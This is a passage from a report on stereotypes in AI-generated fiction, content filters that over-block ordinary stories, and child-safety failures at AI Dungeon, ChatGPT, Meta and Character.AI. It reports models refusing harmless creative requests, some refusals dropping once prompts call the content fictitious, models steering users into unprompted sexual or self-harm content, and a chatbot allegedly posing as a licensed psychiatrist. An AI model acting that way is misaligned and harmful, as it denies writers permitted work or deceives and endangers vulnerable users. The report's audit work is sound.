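There is little evidence on current models. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *MIRAGE*, describe a larger version of the test on six newer models, but they label the rates in their main results table as placeholders, so the paper doesn't show whether the bias has shrunk. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) cites studies from 2020 to 2025 that found an association between Islam and violence in models' output. The association may not carry over from stories to other tasks. In a loan-approval test reported in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), GPT-3.5-turbo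 slightly favoured Muslim applicants in most comparisons.

Models also show group bias outside religion. For *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 models complete openings such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, and some with further training, wrote favourably about the speaker's own group and disparaged outsiders.

### Gender in generated stories

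Gender bias in stories is usually milder in tone and harder to notice. *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories* (Lucy and Bamman, 2021) used single-sentence openings, each about one of 2,154 characters from 402 contemporary novels. GPT-3 continued each character's ten openings five times each, producing about 108,000 stories. The study compared these with passages from the novels that began with the same sentences.

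GPT-3's stories about women contained more about family, feelings and bodies, while its stories about men contained more about politics, war, sport and crime. It also described women more by their appearance and portrayed them as less powerful. However, women generally scored highest on words related to intellect.

Lucy and Bamman tested whether GPT-3 was simply continuing domestic scenes in which the novelists had put their female characters. The openings contained no "he" or "she", and GPT-3 sometimes made the same character a man in one story and a woman in another. In 7,334 paired stories with identical openings, the differences in topic, appearance and power remained, but the difference in intellect did not.

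The family topic took up 0.7 percentage points more of the paired stories about women than of those about men. That is about a third of an average topic's share, because the analysis divided the text into 50 topics, which average 2% each. Nobody would notice the difference in one story, but it could matter to a child who reads hundreds.

Openings that gave a character a verb associated with high power didn't make female characters more powerful, and these characters were still less powerful on average than male characters as a whole. Openings with verbs about thinking did make characters more intellectual.

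The novels contained much the same gender differences, so GPT-3 was largely reproducing its sources. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) similarly reports that both GPT-3.5 and human writers on Reddit associated female protagonists more with appearance and less with intellect than male ones, and made them less dominant.

Later results are mixed. In *Experimental Narratives* (2023), GPT-4 wrote more varied characters than human participants did, and a quarter of its stories, only about ten, had a same-sex couple. Those stories were all about a creator who falls in love with an artificial human. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT's stories had too many women in traditionally female jobs and also in some traditionally male ones, possibly because of efforts to avoid bias.

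Neutral prompts may increase gender bias. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) analyses about 150,000 children's stories from five models. Gender bias was greater when the prompt gave no character traits than when it included traits stereotypically associated with either gender. A parent who types only "tell me a bedtime story" leaves most choices, including the characters' traits, to the model.

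### Why filters miss stereotypes

A filter scores one text at a time. A story in which a mother bakes bread while the king plans a war would score close to zero for hate, sex and self-harm, so the filter would let it through. The gender bias is visible only across many stories, where the bakers are usually women and the rulers men. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because a threshold low enough to catch these stories would block nearly everything else too.

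Stories can also convey stereotypes by implication. *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference* (2021) describes software that infers the unstated motives, reactions and traits of characters in GPT-2's stories. A classifier given only these inferences guessed the protagonist's gender correctly 68% of the time. Standard bias tests reveal little about bias in stories. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) cites earlier work that found no significant correlation between scores on these tests and models' behaviour in longer texts, including bedtime stories.

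A better test is to change one detail and compare many stories. *Once Upon a Bias* proposes that when nobody has stated a preference, changing a child's gender should not systematically narrow the roles and activities in the child's stories. A service could check this before launch, but it would need to change the model or its instructions to fix a failure, because the filter setting makes no difference.

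A filter can turn a model's bias into worse service for some users. Suppose a service generates four candidates per turn, blocks any that contain violence and shows one that passes, or an error message if none do. The filter would hide the violence from every user, but at GPT-3's 2021 rates of violent completions, a writer with Muslim characters would get an error message in about 19% of turns (0.66⁴), compared with about 0.05% (0.15⁴) for a writer with Christian characters.

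Filters and safety training can also add their own bias by treating the mention of an identity as a problem, as OpenAI's early classifier did with the phrase "black women". Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, in *We Don't Talk About That*, had models write stories in Swedish and English. The stories often treated dominant identities as the default, and the models' safeguards could treat discussion of identity itself as inappropriate. An author who wants a gay or Muslim heroine then has to specify that identity, which makes a block more likely.

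## How often filters block ordinary fiction

Over-blocking occurs when a filter blocks acceptable text. To measure it, someone has to decide which texts are acceptable. Two American audits based this decision on the existing age ratings of films and television shows.

### Television scripts

The first audit grew out of the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, Haverford College and Penn State wanted to know whether ChatGPT could write television scripts as well as professionals do. ChatGPT often refused to write one, so they decided to study the filter instead.

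Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing GPT’s Content Moderation Guardrails*, found a real first-season script, usually the pilot, for 81 shows on a list of 100 popular ones. They sent each script to OpenAI's moderation endpoint 60 times because its scores for the same text could vary. They also had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write scripts from plot summaries of the shows' first seasons.

| Scripts | Share flagged |
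|---|---|
| Real, all 81 | 69.1% |
| Real, rated TV-PG (may not suit younger children) | 50% |
| Real, rated TV-14 (may not suit children under 14) | 71% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 18.6% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 17.2% |

OpenAI allowed people to use ChatGPT from the age of 13, but its moderation endpoint flagged most American television scripts rated suitable for 14-year-olds.

Violence was the main reason texts were flagged. The researchers inferred from the scores and flags that the endpoint flagged a text when its violence score passed about 0.62 or its sexual score passed about 0.53. Even after they divided each score by its threshold to make the categories comparable, violence scored well above the others. Among the generated scripts, those for the superhero series *Luke Cage* and *Daredevil* drew the most flags. Scripts for the animated shows *The Simpsons*, *South Park* and *Rick and Morty*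 also drew many flags because they scored high for harassment, as the characters in these shows constantly insult each other.

The endpoint flagged 69% of the real scripts, but an unknown share of them would have stayed readable in ChatGPT. At the time, ChatGPT left some flagged text on the screen under an orange warning and hid the rest behind a red notice. The endpoint returns only a flag, which doesn't distinguish between the two. The audit therefore doesn't quite support the statement by Sorelle Friedler, one of the researchers, in Penn Engineering's *Censoring Creativity* (2024) that these scripts "wouldn't make it through the content filters".

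The real scripts were also very long, at 11,728 words on average. The generated ones ran to about 576 words in a trial of the prompt. One fight could be enough to flag a whole episode, whereas a story service usually checks a few sentences or paragraphs at a time. Suppose that a script consists of 20 independent pieces and that one flagged piece flags the script. If every piece has the same chance *q* of a flag, then

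1 − (1 − *q*)²⁰ = 0.691,

which gives a *q* of about 5.7%. The estimate is very rough, and the true share would be higher if some scripts are much more violent than others. Still, a writer working in short passages would probably have met a flag far less often than the headline figure suggests.

The 69% figure applies to a version of the endpoint that OpenAI replaced within weeks. The researchers could no longer run that version, and their first tests of its successor showed major changes.

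The audit also found signs that some filtering was beginning to happen in the model itself. Mahomed and colleagues searched the generated scripts for phrases typical of a refusal and found them in 43 of GPT-4's responses and none of GPT-3.5's. Some of these were about length or copyright. For an episode of *Sex Education*, GPT-4 declined because the material might be explicit, then wrote a full script anyway. An audit of the moderation endpoint alone would miss these refusals.

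### Five filters and thousands of plot summaries

Three members of that team took part in a larger audit. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested five moderation systems on 23,722 texts, mostly summaries of films and television episodes. They counted a summary as acceptable if the film was rated no higher than PG-13 or the episode no higher than TV-14. For comparison, they ran the same systems on more than half a million online comments and other short texts that people had labelled.

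Three of the systems return a plain verdict, which gives a false positive rate:

| System | Acceptable comments flagged | Acceptable summaries and similar texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's endpoint | 20% | 3% |
| Llama Guard | 20% | 6% |
| Claude, with Anthropic's moderation prompt | 60% | 8% |

OpenAI's 3% isn't directly comparable with the 69%, because the 3% comes from summaries and the 69% from scripts. A summary might only mention that a detective was stabbed, while a script shows the stabbing. The researchers expected to find little inappropriate content in their summaries, since most came from Wikipedia and film databases. The 3% is therefore probably too low an estimate for a novelist who writes scenes, and 69% is too high for anyone whose text the filter checks a page at a time.

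Violence was again the most common cause. The researchers read 50 wrongly flagged or high-scoring texts from each system. For four of the five systems, about half or more of these texts contained violence, often a shooting or an action sequence. In 34 of the 50 texts from the fifth system, Llama Guard, they found no violence, sex, hate, politics or religion, and many of the descriptions looked harmless.

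The errors also varied by group. Proebsting and colleagues divided the false positive rate for texts about a group by the rate for all texts. A ratio above 1 means the filter wrongly flags texts about that group more often than texts overall. For texts about men, OpenAI's ratio was about 5, and Claude wrongly flagged about a quarter of the acceptable ones. Films about men may contain more fights, and the researchers could not fully separate a story's subject matter from the people in it. Differences in subject matter less easily explain why filters tended to flag stories about disability for self-harm and stories about non-Christian religions for hate. Some differences persisted in a set of stock phrases where only the identity word changed, so the words themselves must account for part of the problem.

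### How the threshold changes the result

The makers of *Rushes*, a set of six interactive adventure games, published severity counts that show how much over-blocking can depend on one setting. GPT-4o wrote the stories, and Microsoft's Azure filter rated 3,982 generated texts in its four categories. Adding up the counts from each severity level upwards gives the share that a service would block:

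| Blocking starts at | Blocked for violence | Blocked in any category |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,256 (31.5%) | 1,308 (32.8%) |
| Medium (Azure's default) | 114 (2.9%) | 126 (3.2%) |
| High | 1 (0.03%) | 2 (0.05%) |

Raising the threshold by one level cuts the blocked share to about a tenth, and raising it by another level cuts the share to almost nothing. Violence accounts for nearly all of the blocking at the two lower settings.

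Players made 5.4 choices per game on average. If each choice led to one new text and the blocks were independent, about one game in six would have run into a block at Azure's default. At the strictest setting, nearly nine in ten would have. Few players would put up with that, unless the service replaced the blocked text without their noticing.

The researchers reviewed all the content by hand and approved it, and no player used the button for reporting a problem. If they approved all 3,982 texts, every block in the table would be a false positive by their standard, including the 126 at the default setting. But they made the games themselves, and the players were volunteers from an Xbox programme who like this kind of story. Other audiences, such as parents choosing a bedtime story, might well want some of these texts blocked.

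GPT-4o is also a safety-trained model, and the researchers gave it the outline of each story. A player who types in his own ideas could easily get more violence and more blocks.

### Refusals in a test of story tools

Current models still refuse harmless creative requests, sometimes for reasons that have nothing to do with sex or violence. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026) tested 34 AI tools on designing interactive stories, with tasks such as writing dialogue, inventing puzzles and drawing maps. Claude Fable 5 refused four of the prompts as "violative cyber content", and kept refusing them on repeated attempts. One prompt asked for a plot to fit a partly designed game, one for a set of game rules and two for puzzles.

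Fable 5 refused four prompts, less than a tenth of the text prompts, and still had the second-highest overall score. The refusals are notable mainly because they came from protections against cyberattacks, which seemed to have little to do with fiction. The filter may misclassify a puzzle about getting through a locked door as a request for help breaking into a computer, but this is a guess. Fable 5 is also one of the two models on which FAR.AI's testers found no universal jailbreak. That fits the idea that strong protection causes some false alarms, but four prompts are too few to establish it.

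Among the image generators, GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Claude Sonnet 5, which the researchers used as a judge, twice refused to rate a puzzle that a Gemini model had written.

Some of the refusals disappeared when Koenitz and colleagues repeated the request or stated that the content was fictitious. Others had nothing to do with safety. One model wouldn't explain a character's childhood fear of bananas, to avoid inventing facts about a game it had no information on. The researchers solved this by telling the models that they were designers inventing a story. Counting every refusal as over-blocking would wrongly attribute some misunderstandings to the filter.

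### What writers say

Surveys of complaints are better evidence of what over-blocking is like than of how often it happens, because the people who complain are self-selected. In a study described by the University of Chicago, Lan Gao and colleagues read the published policies of 14 generative AI tools and more than a thousand Reddit posts about moderation. Users generally said the tools were good at blocking obviously malicious content, but fiction writers complained of blocks on violence in historical and fantasy stories. People also reported that identical requests could get different results, and that failed requests got only a generic explanation.

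One user was "afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings" and ended up not using the tool. A provider's count of blocked requests may not include such writers, because they have stopped sending requests.

The comedians in *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024) had similar complaints about writing with language models. One said that a model wouldn't write dark material for him because "it sort of thought I was going to commit suicide". Another argued that writers don't need the filter because they can leave out whatever they dislike. That is reasonable for a comedian drafting alone, but someone who reads generated text as it appears can't remove anything before seeing it.

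In March 2026, users of Google AI Studio, a website for trying out Gemini models, began complaining about a change in its filter. According to the thread *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?* on Google's developer forum, the filter used to cut off a response at the flagged point and leave the earlier text on the screen. From about 10 March, users said, the whole response disappeared, and changing the safety settings made no difference. One person reported losing a scene about a child eating ice cream in a café with his mother. Another claimed that the filter blocked anger, fear and even tears of happiness.

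These are claims by annoyed users, and nobody in the thread measured how often filters blocked ordinary fiction. A few posted their prompts, but a filter may also respond to earlier parts of a conversation that forum readers don't see.

In one reply, a writer who is apparently on Google's staff said that the filtering "seems to be working as intended" and that AI Studio "is not a creative writing platform", but had not seen the change and asked for a recording. The reply neither confirms nor rules out a deliberate change. Nobody in the thread cites an announcement from Google.

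Google's fixed protections may explain why the settings seemed to do nothing. An overcautious check for child sexual abuse material might flag a scene with a child, such as the one in the café, but that would not explain why the tears were blocked.

Erasing a finished response also does little for a reader who wanted protection. Several users said they had watched the text appear before it vanished, so anyone it could upset had already read it. Erasing the passage may keep it out of the rest of the conversation, where it could lead the model further in the same direction. But the writer loses the acceptable part of the scene along with the rest.

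### Whether over-blocking weakens the default

Some critics argue that strict filters defeat their own purpose. If a filter keeps blocking a writer's battle scenes, they say, she will turn it off or move to a service without one, and will then have less protection than a more lenient filter would have given her.

The first step of this argument is well documented. The audits show that filters flag acceptable fiction, and the next section covers false positives from a live service, AI Dungeon. Some writers clearly resent this, but there is little evidence beyond that. One AI Studio user says he has moved his projects to competitors, and the Reddit user quoted above gave up on a tool, but neither says he chose an unfiltered service. Sudowrite's promise of a mode that would never take offence suggests that the company saw demand for one, though an advertisement doesn't show how many people switched,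 or why.

No study in this report tracks what writers do after a wrongful block. That many of them disable the filter, and then see more text they didn't want, is therefore conjecture. Someone who leaves a strict service for another company's safety-trained model may be about as well protected as before.

A small calculation shows how many people would have to leave for the argument to work. Suppose that a strict filter misses 2% of forbidden passages and a lenient one misses 10%, that everyone keeps the lenient one on, and that a share *d* of users would turn the strict one off. With the strict filter as the default, the average share of forbidden passages that gets through is

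0.02 × (1 − *d*) + *d*.

This passes 10% when *d* is a little over 8%. The figures are invented, but they show that a fairly small minority could cancel the strict filter's advantage if the average were what mattered.

Defenders of a strict default can reply that the average mixes two different groups. People who keep the strict filter see a fifth as many forbidden passages as they would with the lenient one. Most of those who turn it off have asked to see more, so it is odd to count their exposure as a failure of protection. On this view, a strict default can suit children, cautious readers and anyone who never opens the settings, while novelists can change it.

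The reply is persuasive where readers each have their own setting, as players of AI Dungeon do. It is much weaker for a story app built on Gemini or Azure, where the developer chooses for everybody. If complaints from horror fans persuade the developer to loosen the filter or turn it off, the app's youngest readers lose that protection too. A provider that wants developers to keep its default despite such complaints has a good reason to let them set the filter separately for each user, as Azure does.

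A service can also make a strict filter less annoying. Gao and colleagues recommend warnings instead of blocks where possible, which would let a writer keep the scene. A service can instead replace blocked text before anyone sees it. This let Redwood's injury classifier reject about 25% of harmless continuations with hardly any loss of quality. But a warning doesn't stop a child from reading on, and a replacement won't satisfy a writer whose plot requires the duel to end in a death.

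## AI Dungeon and role-play services used by minors

AI Dungeon is a text adventure in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. Since 2019 its maker, the Utah company Latitude, has tried a filter that players could switch off, a strict filter that got some players banned, and a fixed limit combined with adjustable levels. This history is well documented, partly because Latitude later published an account of its mistakes. That account and the press reports from 2021 explain what went wrong and often why, but they don't give the number of stories the filter checked, so the failure rate can't be worked out from them.

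### A safe mode that players could turn off

Latitude launched AI Dungeon in December 2019, and within six weeks it had more than a million players, according to Utah Business. Its founder, Nick Walton, had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-2 on about 30 megabytes of text, made up of interactive stories published by members of a website and some fantasy game books. *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (Simonite, 2021) reports that OpenAI gave Latitude early access to a more powerful model, GPT-3, in the summer of 2020 and used the game in its marketing.

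The game's Safe Mode was on by default, but any player could turn it off. When the Utah Business reporter turned it off, an adventure about a princess rescuing her kingdom soon became extremely graphic. Walton told the reporter that makers of an ordinary game have to program every possible event, whereas with a language model everything is possible from the start and the makers have to add limits. In February 2021 he said Latitude wanted to help players avoid content they disliked and did not intend to police their stories.

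The reporter believed that Safe Mode kept everything suitable for a family film. Latitude later admitted that unwanted scenes had got through even with the mode on. In AI Dungeon's guidebook, the company calls judging the safety of generated text a very difficult task and concedes that it is "one we haven't done well on in the past". The admission rests on player complaints, so it shows that the default failed some of the people who relied on it, but not how many.

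### The filter of April 2021

In early 2021, some players were using AI Dungeon to produce stories that sexualised children. Accounts differ on who acted first. Latitude's *OpenAI and Filters* states that the company became aware of such stories among those players had published and raised the matter with OpenAI. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, which draws on WIRED's reporting, states that OpenAI discovered the problem through a new monitoring system and demanded immediate action. Both accounts may be partly true, but Latitude's presents the company more favourably.

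Some players reported sexual scenes that they had done nothing to prompt, according to Techdirt. Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety work at OpenAI, remembers something similar among GPT-3's users that year. He told WIRED, in remarks relayed by GMX, that even if users had no interest in erotic role-play, "the AI might steer you there".

According to Latitude, OpenAI gave it a choice between building its own filter in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's, which would also have blocked sex between adults and fantasy violence. A combat game could hardly have worked with OpenAI's filter. Latitude thought that OpenAI might cut off its access if it did neither, so it built its own filter in a hurry.

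Latitude activated the filter on 26 April without announcing it. Players started getting the message "The AI doesn't know what to say" and had to guess the reason. The company explained in a blog post the next day that it was testing a system to block sexual content involving minors.

The filter made some absurd mistakes. TechSpot reported that it blocked "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop". It probably matched the low age without checking what the age described. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes a player's story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, which the filter flagged right after a swear word. In another of that player's stories, the filter blocked a mother from hugging her children goodbye before work. Other players posted passages that the filter should have caught but missed.

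Techdirt describes the filter as a blocklist, which would explain why it both flagged harmless passages and missed prohibited ones. AI Dungeon allowed stories to include children and sex between adults, but not sexual content involving children, and a list of words is bad at telling these apart. If the filter looks for sexual words and words about children anywhere in a passage, it will flag a mother who swears while packing a school lunch. It will also fail to recognise that a character is a child when the story gave their age ten turns earlier.

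Players chose which screenshots to post and naturally picked the silliest, so the laptop example is poor evidence of how the filter treated an average turn. But Latitude itself writes that false positives made it difficult to create stories even for players who understood the rule, which suggests that such errors were not rare.

### Wrongful bans and human readers

In 2021, AI Dungeon writers could lose their accounts over a false positive, rather than the usual single passage, because the first version of the system banned people automatically. Latitude admits that it banned some players by mistake.

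When forbidden text is rare, most of what a filter flags may be acceptable (see the earlier arithmetic on thresholds). In that case, a service that bans users on the first flag would mostly ban people whose text was acceptable, while a service that only replaces the flagged passage can tolerate the errors.

Latitude used human reviewers to check flags, but this caused a second revolt because the reviewers read players' private, unpublished stories. If a flag looked correct, they might also read the player's other stories for signs of prohibited use, according to Vice. Walton said that this happened in "very few cases". Latitude later wrote that OpenAI's rules had required it to review stories by hand.

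The stories were often very private. Around the same time, a security researcher found a flaw that exposed what players had typed, and estimated that about a third of the stories were sexually explicit. One player told Vice that she used the game to work through her experience of childhood abuse, and compared the new policy to finding a hidden camera in her bedroom. Players like her had good reason to quit even if the filter never flagged them.

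Latitude ended the manual review in August 2021. Techdirt also describes a new agreement between Latitude and OpenAI, under which the game sent requests that triggered OpenAI's filter to one of Latitude's own models instead of blocking them. The game ran more slowly on those models, but the player could continue.

Under that arrangement, OpenAI's filter determined which company's model wrote a scene. It kept OpenAI's model from writing text that OpenAI didn't want to produce, but it didn't help players who wanted to avoid such scenes, because another model then wrote them under Latitude's looser policy.

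### Punished for the model's text

Players examined the texts Latitude had used to fine-tune its model and found unsafe material. Latitude concedes that it should have screened the data better. It removed the material and trained a new model.

Unsafe scenes kept appearing. Latitude says it then found unsafe data in the base model too, which OpenAI controlled and Latitude could not retrain. In some cases, the model put forbidden content into a player's story and the system banned the player for it.

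Latitude's admission about its own data is credible because it had nothing to gain from making it. Its claim about OpenAI's model calls for more caution, because Latitude had parted with OpenAI by the time it wrote this and offers no evidence. Still, the claim fits what Adler said about GPT-3, and in the experiments described earlier, models without safety training wrote toxic text after harmless openings.

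The bans also exposed a flaw that a more accurate filter would not have fixed. The player and the model write an AI Dungeon story together, and scoring the text doesn't show which of them is responsible for it. Latitude could have recorded who wrote each line, but that might not have settled the question, because a player may have steered the model towards a scene with hints or only pressed a key to continue. The safest course for a service that can't judge intent is to block the text without punishing anyone, which Latitude eventually did.

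### Players who left

The revolt is relevant to the argument that strict filters drive people to services with none. About three weeks after the filter appeared, Utah Business reported that the game's rating in Google's app store had dropped from as high as 4.8 to 2.6. A new competitor, NovelAI, promised to avoid Latitude's mistakes and used GPT-Neo, an open model outside OpenAI's control. More than 6,000 people joined NovelAI's chat server within days, before it had a product to test.

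This is better evidence than the complaints from individual writers in the previous section, because thousands of people took some action. But joining a chat server takes little effort, and nobody counted how many of them stopped using AI Dungeon. Many were also angry about strangers reading their stories. A filter with the same error rate but no human readers might have driven away far fewer players.

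### A fixed limit and three levels

Latitude calls its later design the Walls Approach. One fixed limit bars the model from writing content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. In private play, a player who runs into this limit faces no flag, suspension or ban, according to AI Dungeon's guidebook. The game generates several candidate responses for each turn, so a player often won't notice that one of them failed.

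Published stories, however, have to follow community guidelines. An automatic rater sorts published scenarios, the starting points that players share, into Everyone, Teen, Mature or Unrated. Authors who disagree can ask for a human to review the rating.

OpenAI enforces the fixed limit more strictly than Latitude. It bans ChatGPT accounts that try to get the model to write sexual or abusive stories about minors, according to its account of its work against child exploitation. Unlike Latitude's rule, a ban stops someone from retrying until the filter misses. But Latitude has already seen the effects of bans triggered by a faulty filter. Which policy is better depends largely on how accurate the detection is, and neither company publishes an error rate.

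Latitude's *Understanding AI Dungeon System Settings* warns that the fixed filter is "not always 100% accurate". When the filter stops a story, a notice appears, and a player who thinks it was wrong can report the mistake and go on playing. The story then goes to Latitude anonymously for review. This seems to conflict with the guidebook's promise that humans never review such cases. The two may be consistent, because Latitude's *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?* makes an exception for players who give permission, and reporting a mistake may count as permission.

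For everything else, the player chooses a safety threshold. The game sends the model's output to Hive, an outside company whose software returns a safety score, and compares the score with that threshold. Latitude introduced this scoring to replace Safe Mode. Latitude says that Hive deletes the text immediately and doesn't train on it.

| Level | Rough film equivalent | What Latitude says it does | Condition |
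|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (default) | PG | Prevents sexual, hateful, violent or triggering content | None |
| Moderate | PG-13 | Reduces some of that content | None |
| Mature | R | Doesn't limit mature, violent or triggering content | Player confirms being 18 or over |

The strict default is right for a game that a child might open, but "prevents" is too strong a word. No classifier described in this report catches everything, and Latitude gives no figures for how often the Safe level fails. The help pages also don't mention any check on the age confirmation, so a fourteen-year-old can presumably click through it.

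The safety level applies to the whole account and overrides the scenario's rating. Latitude's *What are the AI Safety Settings?* explains that a player on the Safe level who starts a scenario written for adults gets a tamer version. This protects younger players who pick an adult scenario by accident.

A separate setting controls which published content a player finds when browsing. In a 2023 copy of Latitude's *Playing AI Dungeon*, that setting also defaulted to Safe, but in the current guidebook it defaults to Teen. The rating scheme has changed since then, so the two defaults may be similar. Still, new players now get different default protection when reading other people's stories than when generating their own.

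Latitude has also dropped a tool that let players list words they didn't want to see. The tool lowered the scores of particular tokens before the model picked one, and Latitude found that it worked badly. A word can consist of several tokens that also occur in harmless words, and many newer models don't allow this kind of adjustment. Players now have to write instructions describing what they want to avoid, and the model may not follow them. The change matters more than the three levels to someone who can't bear to read about drowning, for example, because no filter category covers it.

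A player on the Mature level may still see a refusal inside the story. The refusal comes from the model, not from AI Dungeon's filters. Latitude calls it a "model hallucination" and blames censored training data, but safety training seems a more likely cause.

### ChatGPT accounts registered to minors

AI Dungeon relies on players to state their own age. Services that apply a stricter default to minors need to know which users are minors, but the ChatGPT fault of April 2025 shows that this isn't enough. According to htxt, the technology site TechCrunch tested ChatGPT's guardrails and found that it would produce graphic erotica, including on an account registered to someone under 18. OpenAI blamed a bug and said it was deploying a fix.

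OpenAI had the age on file and a rule against this content for minors, but the service failed to apply the rule. Better age prediction would not have helped, and neither would a parent who checked the date of birth on the account. The case does not show how many teenagers received such text, or for how long. Those figures would have to come from OpenAI's own records.

In December 2025, OpenAI published principles for how its models should treat users aged 13 to 17, in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). The following month it introduced age prediction, described earlier. According to *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), OpenAI applies the safer settings by default when it is unsure of someone's age or has incomplete information. Besides the gore and role-play covered by the "Reduce sensitive content" setting, these settings reduce depictions of self-harm, dangerous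 viral challenges and content that promotes extreme dieting.

Defaulting to the teen settings when a user's age is in doubt inconveniences adults, who can remove the restrictions by proving their age. This seems better than treating a teenager as an adult, but Common Sense Media's tests suggest that the protections can fail even after the system has recognised a teenager.

### Meta's written rules

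Meta's own rules allowed its chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, according to an internal document that Reuters revealed in August 2025. The rules prohibited more explicit content. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages mistakes and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

Measuring a filter's accuracy would not have revealed this, because a classifier learns from examples that people label according to the policy. If the policy accepts a flirtatious message to a thirteen-year-old, a classifier that passes the message is counted as correct. A filter can therefore have a very low false negative rate and still pass text that almost any parent would want blocked.

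The leaked document is unusually strong evidence of what Meta allowed, but permitted replies aren't necessarily common, so it is weak evidence of what children read. Meta promised to retrain its chatbots to avoid sexual conversations with minors, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. In January 2026, it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready.

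### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI let people create characters and talk to them, and many of the most popular came from games, films and fantasy series. It became the service most closely associated with harm to young users. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had felt he was in love with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. The suit alleged that the company did not alert his parents or offer help when he wrote about suicidal thoughts, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). Other families brought similar suits, and one in Texas alleged that a chatbot had brought up self-harm unprompted.

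Character.AI and Google, which had a licensing deal with it, agreed to settle several of these cases in early 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbots had caused the harm. The number of lawsuits also doesn't show how often the app caused harm among its more than 20 million monthly users, because only a fraction of harmed families would sue, and some teenagers who came to harm would have done so without the app.

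These allegations show what a filter can miss when it scores messages one at a time. A declaration of love from a fictional queen is neither violent nor sexually explicit, so a filter for those categories could let it through. The danger described in the Garcia suit built up over months, as a boy grew attached to a character and confided in it. A self-harm classifier might catch the worst messages, but detecting the attachment would require looking at how long and how often he talked to the character.

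The company tried filtering first. In December 2024, it introduced a separate model for under-18s, with filters on both the user's messages and the model's replies, and a reminder after an hour of continuous use. Some users complained that the characters had become too restricted and bland. In October 2025, the company gave up on making open-ended chat safe for minors and announced that it would ban them from using it. The ban took effect on 25 November.

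Character.AI offered minors Stories in place of open-ended chat with a single character. A user picks a few characters and a genre, supplies or accepts a premise, and then makes choices as the plot develops. Choosing between paths gives a user much less chance to push the model into producing forbidden content than typing freely does. The model still writes the scenes, so it can produce something unsuitable on its own, and Stories needs an output filter as much as AI Dungeon does.

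The ban also depends on knowing who is using the app. Karandeep Anand, then the chief executive, told *Time* magazine in November 2025 that he let his six-year-old daughter use it on his account while he watched. An age check would have correctly identified the account holder as an adult, but it would not have detected the child.

There is little public evidence of how well Stories worked, because the company soon ran into trouble. Kentucky's attorney general sued it in January 2026 for allegedly leading children into self-harm, and Pennsylvania sued in May over a chatbot that allegedly posed as a state-licensed psychiatrist, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Most content filters don't look for the conduct alleged in the second case, and a made-up licence number would score close to zero for sex, violence and hate.

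Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The company blamed high costs along with legal and regulatory pressure. The costs had several causes, and the sources don't separate out the effect of the ban, so the bankruptcy doesn't prove that protecting minors ruins a business.

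On 2 December, the company announced that a new firm, Smirks and Pangs, had won the auction for the app. The accounts and data of under-18s will not go to the buyer, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Adults will keep their characters and chat histories. Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* reported that the sale still needed a judge's approval and that 42 state attorneys general had tried to block the auction over the fate of sensitive data. If the sale goes through, teenagers will lose the accounts they used for Stories. The announcement doesn't specify whether the new owner will let them open new accounts, and it includes no figures on how teenagers used Stories or whether the format was safer.

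### Laws on age checks and protective defaults

The Character.AI lawsuits helped prompt California's legislature to act, and several governments now regulate companion chatbots. The laws' requirements differ considerably, and only some address what a chatbot may write.

| Law | In force | Main requirement | Does age matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | 5 November 2025 | Respond to signs of suicidal thoughts; remind users that they are not talking to a person | No |
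| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | A protocol on suicide and self-harm for everyone; extra protections for minors | Yes, if the operator knows that the user is a minor |
| Australia's age-restricted material codes | 9 March 2026 | Keep chatbots from exposing children to sexual and self-harm content | Yes, with age checks |
| Britain's Online Safety Act | Age checks for pornography phased in during 2025 | Keep pornography from children | Yes, with strong age checks |

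Australia's codes come closest to requiring a protective default for generated text. A company whose companion chatbot can produce sexually explicit material must first establish that a user is an adult, and it faces fines of up to A$49.5 million if it breaks the rules.

Under SB 243, an operator that knows a user is a minor must by default remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is artificial and suggest a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. That clause does not seem to cover a text-only erotic story that doesn't tell the minor to engage in sexual conduct. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

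It is unclear whether SB 243 covers a game like AI Dungeon. The law applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts video game characters, but only those that talk solely about the game and can't discuss subjects such as self-harm or explicit sex. Players can steer an AI Dungeon story toward almost any subject, so the game probably wouldn't qualify. Latitude could still argue that the law doesn't apply because the game's narrator isn't a companion.

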